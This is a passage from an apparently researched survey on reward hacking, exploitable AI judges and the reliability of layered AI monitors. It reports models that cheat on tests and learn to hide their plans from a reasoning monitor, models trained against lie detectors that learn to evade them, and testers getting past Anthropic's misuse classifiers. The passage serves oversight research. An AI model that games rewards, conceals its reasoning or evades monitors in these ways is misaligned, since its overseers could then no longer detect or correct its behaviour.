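| Best of 64 summaries | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Best of 32 assistant replies | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, largest reward models | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, smallest reward models | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Ensembles helped in every row, but they did not stop overoptimisation. With a single small reward model, the score from the larger reward model rose to −0.40 and then fell to −1.78 as the researchers loosened the limit. With five differently pretrained models, it peaked at −0.34 and fell to −0.82, a drop about a third as large. These figures may overstate how much the ensembles helped, because the larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons. The researchers found more overoptimisation when they used PaLM 2, a language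 model that was not trained on those comparisons, as the judge.

Some exploits got high scores from all five reward models in an ensemble. About half of the assistant's replies were written as lists, compared with 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. A program that counted characters or lists would have detected these changes.

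Averaging over an ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share. Suppose each member's error is b + e, where b is common to all members and e is specific to that member. Averaging k members divides the variance of e by k but leaves b unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that training against an ensemble with a shared bias produces the model that the bias favours, however many members the ensemble has.

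*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles, but its labels came from a model rather than from people. Using models from different developers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models from different families, and it kept rising while accuracy on school maths problems fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that different seeds or models don't guarantee different errors once training starts to search for errors.

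### AI judges

Developers also use general language models as judges, without special training on human comparisons. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, using a judge that was given the solution but not the correct answer. Wang could check the solutions against the answer key. The table shows four of the 12 pairings, before and after 150 training steps.

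| Judge | Model in training | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The wrong solutions were fluent. In one that the strongest of these judges accepted, every step was right except the final sum. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so its lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with this reward.

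Most real tasks have no answer key, so researchers use stronger judges as the second check. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions. A training judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three stronger models.

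With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not grow and stayed between 15% and 28%. The weaker judge made about seven times as many such mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or never stated the required point.

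The three models gave different verdicts when the researchers took the rubric away. With the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete but much less concise and somewhat less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, so the model could score higher by adding more. Here the same models detected the problem when they judged without the rubric, so the second detector didn't need to be a different model.

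A stronger judge can also miss the exploitation entirely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Language models trained against them eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them, while the reference judge's scores fell. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

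Models trained against other judges, which wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, also did well with the reference judge. But when the researchers read over 100 answers from one of these models, they found that it consistently avoided the task, which a person who had asked for an essay would have noticed, and produced text that misled judges into giving high marks. Warning the reference judge about this in its instructions didn't help. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, chose the model's creative writing over that of a standard competitor about 90% of the time.

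Liu and colleagues had trained the reasoning judges on the reference judge's written reasoning. When they trained reasoning judges without it, the reference judge's scores exposed the exploitation again. The smaller judges may have picked up the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, although this wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it came from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. A third judge, which rejected almost every empty answer tested, was never exploited.

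The researchers use a measure called exposure, N × p × f, to predict which flaw training will exploit first. N is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of them with the flaw, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 80% of the time earns about two undeserved rewards per step. The flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12 main runs with any exploitation, while the one that fooled the judge most often came first in only six. The researchers had to plant the flaws in the model's earlier training because the model almost never produced them by itself.

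Wang, by contrast, found that training fooled the more accurate judges less. The results are compatible because Wang's models made ordinary mistakes in their solutions, while Lyu and colleagues planted empty answers, which a normal accuracy test would rarely include.

Researchers have also built programs that look for signs of exploitation in training records. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, along with a testbed for planting biases in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which training exploited six of eight planted biases. A "judge-blind" auditing agent flagged all six of those runs. This is encouraging, but six runs are few, and the result doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

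### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, so a monitor can read their reasoning as well as their actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when developers train a model against a monitor that reads this reasoning. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass either by writing working code or by cheating on the tests. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions.

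The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. A little of this training made the model cheat less. With more of it, the model stopped mentioning its plans in its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor missed most of this cheating, but checks on the code itself still showed it.

The cheating was still visible in the code, because the new penalty applied to the reasoning and not to the cheating. But the researchers already knew what these cheats looked like, which makes checking the code much easier. The 60% figure comes from a model trained without the penalty, so it doesn't show how often a monitor that sees only actions would catch a model whose reasoning looks clean. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert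 interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

### Training with a lie detector

Penalising what a monitor flags doesn't always produce evasion. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied which conditions lead to honesty and which lead to evasion. Their lie detector is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts.

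The researchers simulated raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags the lie. The raters gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers then used the raters' comparisons between answers to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average. This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. A model that keeps lying when t is higher has presumably learned which lies the detector misses.

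This happened with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own answers during training. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies got past the detector. When the detector caught over 90%, the model was mostly honest, though one model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies still lied in 8% of its answers.

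DPO, a method that learns only from a fixed set of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. It gives the model little chance to discover which lies go undetected. But the original Llama model already lied in 22% of its answers, so this result partly reflects how little DPO changed the model's behaviour.

Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak limit on how far the model could move from that version led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong limit brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the limit mattered much less.

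The evasive models still left signs. One model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also produced more false positives. With the weakest limit on how much training could change the model, every answer followed the same formula, with a cautious opening and a few words from the background facts. A reader who saw several of these answers would soon notice the pattern.

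Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one it was trained with. Their own detector read the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's answers, so the trained model could evade it only through the wording of those answers. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) studied monitors that read the trained model's own activations. It found that models trained to evade one type of monitor mostly failed to evade other types, but warns that a model that acquired the ability naturally might evade more types.

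## How often different AI judges make the same mistakes

Keeping a second monitor out of training helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss a tenth of bad items may together miss anywhere from almost none to the full tenth, depending on how often they miss the same items.

### The arithmetic of a second detector

Suppose detector A misses a share a of bad items, detector B misses a share b, and the operator flags an item when either detector fires. The joint miss rate is

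J = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The term ab is the rate that independent misses would give, and the rest is the covariance. If each detector misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when the misses are independent. When they correlate at 0.5, it misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Whatever the correlation, J can't be more than the smaller of a and b, or less than a + b − 1.

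Flagging an item when either detector flags it also adds false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent items and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly flags about 2%. A single detector would also catch more bad items if its operator accepted a 2% false-positive rate, so a fair comparison gives the pair and the single detector the same total rate. The table makes this comparison for detectors whose scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for bad and innocent items.

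| Set-up | Total false positives | Bad items missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 10% |
| One detector, lower threshold | 2% | 6.0% |
| Two detectors, misses correlated at 0.5 | 2% | 5.5% |
| Two detectors, independent misses | 2% | 1.0% |
| Two stricter detectors, misses correlated at 0.5 | 1% | 8.7% |
| Two stricter detectors, independent misses | 1% | 2.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second detector helps little more than lowering the first one's threshold would. The pair does somewhat better if the detectors' false alarms also overlap, because the operator can then set looser thresholds. If the false alarms were also correlated at 0.5, the 8.7% in the table would be 7.2%.

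If an evader makes A miss everything, then A's miss rate a is 1, the covariance is zero, and the pair's joint miss rate J equals b. The pair catches only the evaded items that B catches, and B may catch a far smaller share of these than of ordinary bad items. If B normally misses 10% of bad items but misses 70% of the evaded ones, the pair also misses 70% of the evaded ones, and the operator still has to deal with A's false alarms.

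### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from the same specification. It described a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

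Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. That is about ten times the 126 or so tests we would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

For some pairs of programs, the failures overlapped completely. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

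The students made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two students overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

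The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

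### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separately written programs could fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

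E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which failures would coincide if they were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes failures coincide more often than this, even if the programmers never communicate.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

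The effect is much larger when a few items are very hard. Suppose 90% of bad items are easy and 10% are hard, and each detector misses 3% of the easy ones and 73% of the hard ones. Each detector then misses 10% of bad items overall. Two detectors both miss 5.4% of them, and five all miss 2.1%. If the five were independent, they would all miss only 0.001%.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, a single program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote needed 17 versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs, compared with five if the versions failed independently. Adding versions eventually makes the majority more likely to be wrong on inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong.

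### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined shared mistakes among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, Helm, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

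These chance levels assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. Test writers deliberately include plausible wrong answers, so people who got the questions wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. The 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. That measure doesn't apply to detectors, which can miss an item in only one way.

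Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but on Helm, accuracy was more strongly linked to agreement than a shared company was. Models from the same company agreed 2 percentage points more often, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5 or 6 points more agreement. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

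A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a score called CAPA:

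κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy as those being compared would agree if their mistakes were independent. The observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models that lean different ways don't count as fully disagreeing. For example, two detectors that each miss 10% of bad items would agree on 82% of those items if their misses were independent. If both miss the same 5.5% of items, they agree on 91%. When each detector only flags or passes an item, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5, which equals the correlation between their misses.

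Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

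A study of 130 models found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models are now old, and the study shows only a correlation. It still suggests that a monitor is more likely to miss another model's mistakes when the two are similar.

### Whether different model families help

Choosing monitors from different developers is an obvious way to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this approach in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), using 15 open models from five families. Each model judged whether claims were true, and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They also used probes, which read a model's activations instead of its written answer.

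With one kind of probe, the errors of two models correlated at 0.36 on average when the models came from the same family, and at 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower for different-family pairs, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

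The benefit is so small because of how J is calculated. For two detectors that each miss 10%, cutting the correlation by 0.1 lowers the joint miss rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Joint miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator could gain far more by choosing accurate models. Using activation probes instead of written answers lowered the average joint miss rate from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

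Newer models' errors are also only slightly more correlated within families than across them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy tests, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

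k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72%, almost the same as its best member.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%. The judges also shared a tendency to report contradictions where most people saw none, which accounted for half of the wrong verdicts on those 51 items. Human annotators did much better on the same measure of independence, at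 5.8 votes, though human votes had also determined the correct answers.

Flagging an answer when any judge objects could catch mistakes that a majority vote misses, but it would also pass on every judge's false alarms. On a legal test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

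### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

When two monitors agree, an operator can't easily tell whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share a mistake, and the operator can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

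After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't catch cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers look consistent.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the models' activations to find false claims among those that both models had accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. Shared mistakes seem to leave a detectable trace in the activations, but much of that trace is specific to the subject.

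### When every model is wrong at once

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Chen proves this with three models, A, B and C. The table shows two possible patterns of mistakes on four equally common questions.

| Question | Models wrong in pattern 1 | Models wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
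| 4 | B and C | A |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as expected if the two were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The three models are never all wrong on the same question in pattern 1, but they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions in pattern 2. Three fully independent models would all be wrong on an eighth of the questions.

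Chen uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that always gives one of its models' answers, whether it votes or picks a model for each question, can't be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. For a set of detectors in which any one can raise a flag, β measured on bad items is the share of those items that the whole set misses.

The next table gives Chen's measurements, with 95% confidence intervals.

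| Test | Models | Questions all got wrong | β | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to about 3% |
| Science, free answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The two science tests drew on the same questions, so the format seems to explain the difference in results. With 52 models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, even if only by guessing. A detector's yes-or-no verdict is also a multiple-choice answer, so guessing can affect a panel of detectors in the same way. Its members may seem to rarely fail together only because one of them flags items at random, and that member will also flag innocent ones.

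Pairwise correlations can understate how often a large group of models all fail on the same problem. In the maths result, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of the 67 AI models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. Such a prediction is exact by construction for two models and becomes less accurate as the group grows.

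All these rates are based on few events, and some of the shared failures may be marking errors. The best model got only 83.6% of the maths problems right, which seems low for 2026. Chen guarded against marking errors in the programming test by keeping only problems whose known correct solution passed the grader. Five AI judges marked the free-form science answers by majority vote. β would have been 3.8% if one judge's approval had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had been required.

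### Errors under deliberate evasion

These measurements used ordinary items that nobody had altered to fool a particular judge. Eckhardt and Lee's model likewise assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, so hard ones turn up at a steady rate, but an evader can change that rate. In the example with easy and hard items, two detectors both miss 5.4% of ordinary bad items, but they would both miss 53% if an evader submitted only hard ones. The misses on those items would be uncorrelated because the items are all equally hard, so a low correlation would offer no protection.

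Evasion can also produce items unlike any in the ordinary sample, and these may fool only one of two detectors or both. For example, the evasion system StealthRL hid nearly all of its rewritten texts from Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT but hardly any from RADAR. About 99% of those texts must therefore have got past both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, while at most 1% got past both Binoculars and RADAR. Nobody could have worked out either result from how often the detectors made the same mistakes on the original texts.

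Under attack, whether two monitors rely on the same evidence can matter more than whether the same company built them. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested AI monitors that approve payments and found that the monitors an attacker reliably fooled into approving the same fraud were those that relied on the same source of evidence. Two monitors from different model families can therefore both approve the same forged invoice, even if their ordinary mistakes rarely coincide.

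## Layered checks in deployed AI systems and in EU marking rules

Companies that run AI systems already combine several checks. How much each extra check catches depends on whether it uses different evidence from the others, as with the payment monitors, and on how the company connects the checks.

### Cascades and parallel checks

In a parallel arrangement, every detector examines every item, and any of them can flag it. In a cascade, the first detector examines every item and passes on only the ones it flags. The second then decides about those items, so it can't catch anything the first one missed.

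Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of bad items and wrongly flag 1% of innocent ones. If they run in parallel, the pair misses only the bad items that both detectors miss, whereas a cascade misses every bad item that either detector misses.

| Arrangement | Detectors' mistakes | Bad items missed | Innocent items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Independent | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Parallel | Correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
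| Cascade | Independent | 19.0% | 0.01% |
| Cascade | Correlated at 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.5% |

When both layers miss the same bad items, the parallel pair catches fewer of them but the cascade catches more, because one layer is less likely to miss what the other has caught. A second layer that uses different evidence benefits a cascade by reducing false alarms.

Operators can avoid most of the 19% by setting the first threshold very low. If the first detector misses only 1% of bad items and passes 10% of harmless ones to the second, the cascade misses between 10% and 11% of bad items. That is only slightly worse than using the second detector alone, and the second detector has to check only about a tenth of the traffic. But an evasion that gets past the first detector still gets past the whole cascade, however good the second detector is.

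### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

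The two classifiers ran in parallel, one checking requests and the other checking replies, so neither covered the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found ways past both. Some requests looked harmless until the model had begun to answer them, and some replies looked harmless without the request, so detecting the misuse required checking the two together.

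Evasion of this kind can make the model less useful to the evader. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without any disguise, but 32.3% and 49% under two of the disguises. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two disguises because it suggests that evaders could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's researchers then replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they tried a cascade in which a model about a third of the size screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% to the larger classifier. The final system replaces the smaller model with a probe that reads the activations of the Claude model it protects.

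The table compares the four systems, with costs given relative to the separate classifiers. It counts an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
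| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and clear, but the security gains are less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but by chance would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the test questions and the testers' rewards along the way. No tester in the reward programme got all eight answers from either cascade at that level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal attacks on the cascade of text classifiers, using considerable effort and automated tools.

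Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The improvement appears much smaller in their table, where their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system also had a slightly higher refusal rate than the two systems before it. Its rate comes from a month in which it scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any, so it counts conversations the system would have refused. Some of those refusals may have been justified.

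### How the probe and the classifier share the work

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

At each token t, the probe computes a score

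z = w·ψ + b,

where ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. It then averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as somewhat suspicious. The researchers therefore weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. This suits a system in which a single flag can stop the reply, because positions the probe rates as harmless count for very little and a confident false alarm counts heavily.

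During the month of testing, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system refuses any exchange that scores above zero and passes an exchange to the classifier if the probe's score is above −2. An exchange that scores −1 on the probe and 4 on the classifier gets a combined score of 1.25, so the system refuses it even though the probe alone would have let it through. The classifier can also clear an exchange that the probe rated as harmful. Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that reached the classifier ended in refusal. But the classifier would never have read the exchange if the probe had scored it −3, and the probe is the only check on about 94.5% of traffic.

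The two layers seem to pick up different things. Cunningham and colleagues ran both on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks and found that their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging those of two text classifiers, even though the second pair needed more compute. The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which inflates every pair's results, but the probe and text classifier did nearly as well with equal weights.

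The difference lies in the evidence, since the probe reads the protected model's internal activity and the text classifier reads the words. It can't come from the training examples, because the probe was trained on a quarter of the same set, with labels from a text classifier. One drawback of using internal activity is that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifier did.

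About 1.4% of the recorded attacks succeeded against the probe alone, at a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Those attackers could not adapt to the probe. The 198,000 later attempts are better evidence because the testers were attacking the whole system and could change their approach when it refused.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic's classifiers screen for misuse by customers, while OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes layers that monitor the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation, after which people respond.

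As in Anthropic's system, the first two layers should have different evidence if the reviewer reads the written record of what the agent did. The later layers add new evidence only if they check something outside that record, such as whether a file the agent reported saving exists. If they only reread the record more carefully, a misleading one could fool them all.

Putting human review last makes sense when agents produce far more work than anyone could read. But if reviewers see only the cases that earlier layers pass on, they can't catch what those layers miss. Someone has to check unflagged work to find out how much gets through.

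OpenAI evaluates the system in several ways, which differ in how well they could reveal such misses. Tests on recorded incidents can include only incidents that somebody noticed, the same problem that affects studies of retracted papers. Simulated attacks avoid this problem but depend on the testers' imagination. Audits of current traffic can find failures that nobody thought of, if the auditors include work that no monitor flagged. Even then, finding rare failures requires large samples. If one session in 10,000 contained a missed failure, an audit of 1,000 random sessions would have about a 10% chance of including one.

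The company also tries to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing. In the 2025 experiment, its penalty for suspicious reasoning created that incentive.

### Sixteen models as monitors of coding agents

A company that uses a language model as a reviewer has to choose a model and the score that triggers an alarm. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models in this role. The researchers took real sessions in which AI agents wrote software and had a language model insert a failure into each, such as a password left in a file or an unauthorised deletion. This produced 2,904 sessions. Each monitor read each finished session in full and rated the failure from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

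The table shows two sessions. In the first, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full process on live company data. In the second, an agent saved an access token in a shared file, but that kind of token is publicly visible anyway.

| Monitor | Ran a process on live data | Saved a public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
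| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, both GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have caught the first agent, but every Claude model would have missed it. GPT-5.5 would also have raised a false alarm about the token.

The monitors may have disagreed despite noticing the same things. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation in the first session but called its effect trivial, because the fix had worked and the system was internal. Apollo Research often saw Claude models do this. An operator can partly correct such leniency by lowering the threshold. With an alarm threshold of 5, Opus 4.8 would have caught the first agent without flagging the token. Lowering the threshold helps much less with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which mostly failed to flag violations at all.

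Averaging several models' scores worked better than running one model several times. A lenient model gives similarly lenient scores each time, but averaging its score with a severe model's partly cancels out their biases. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) similarly found that the best trio of different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor.

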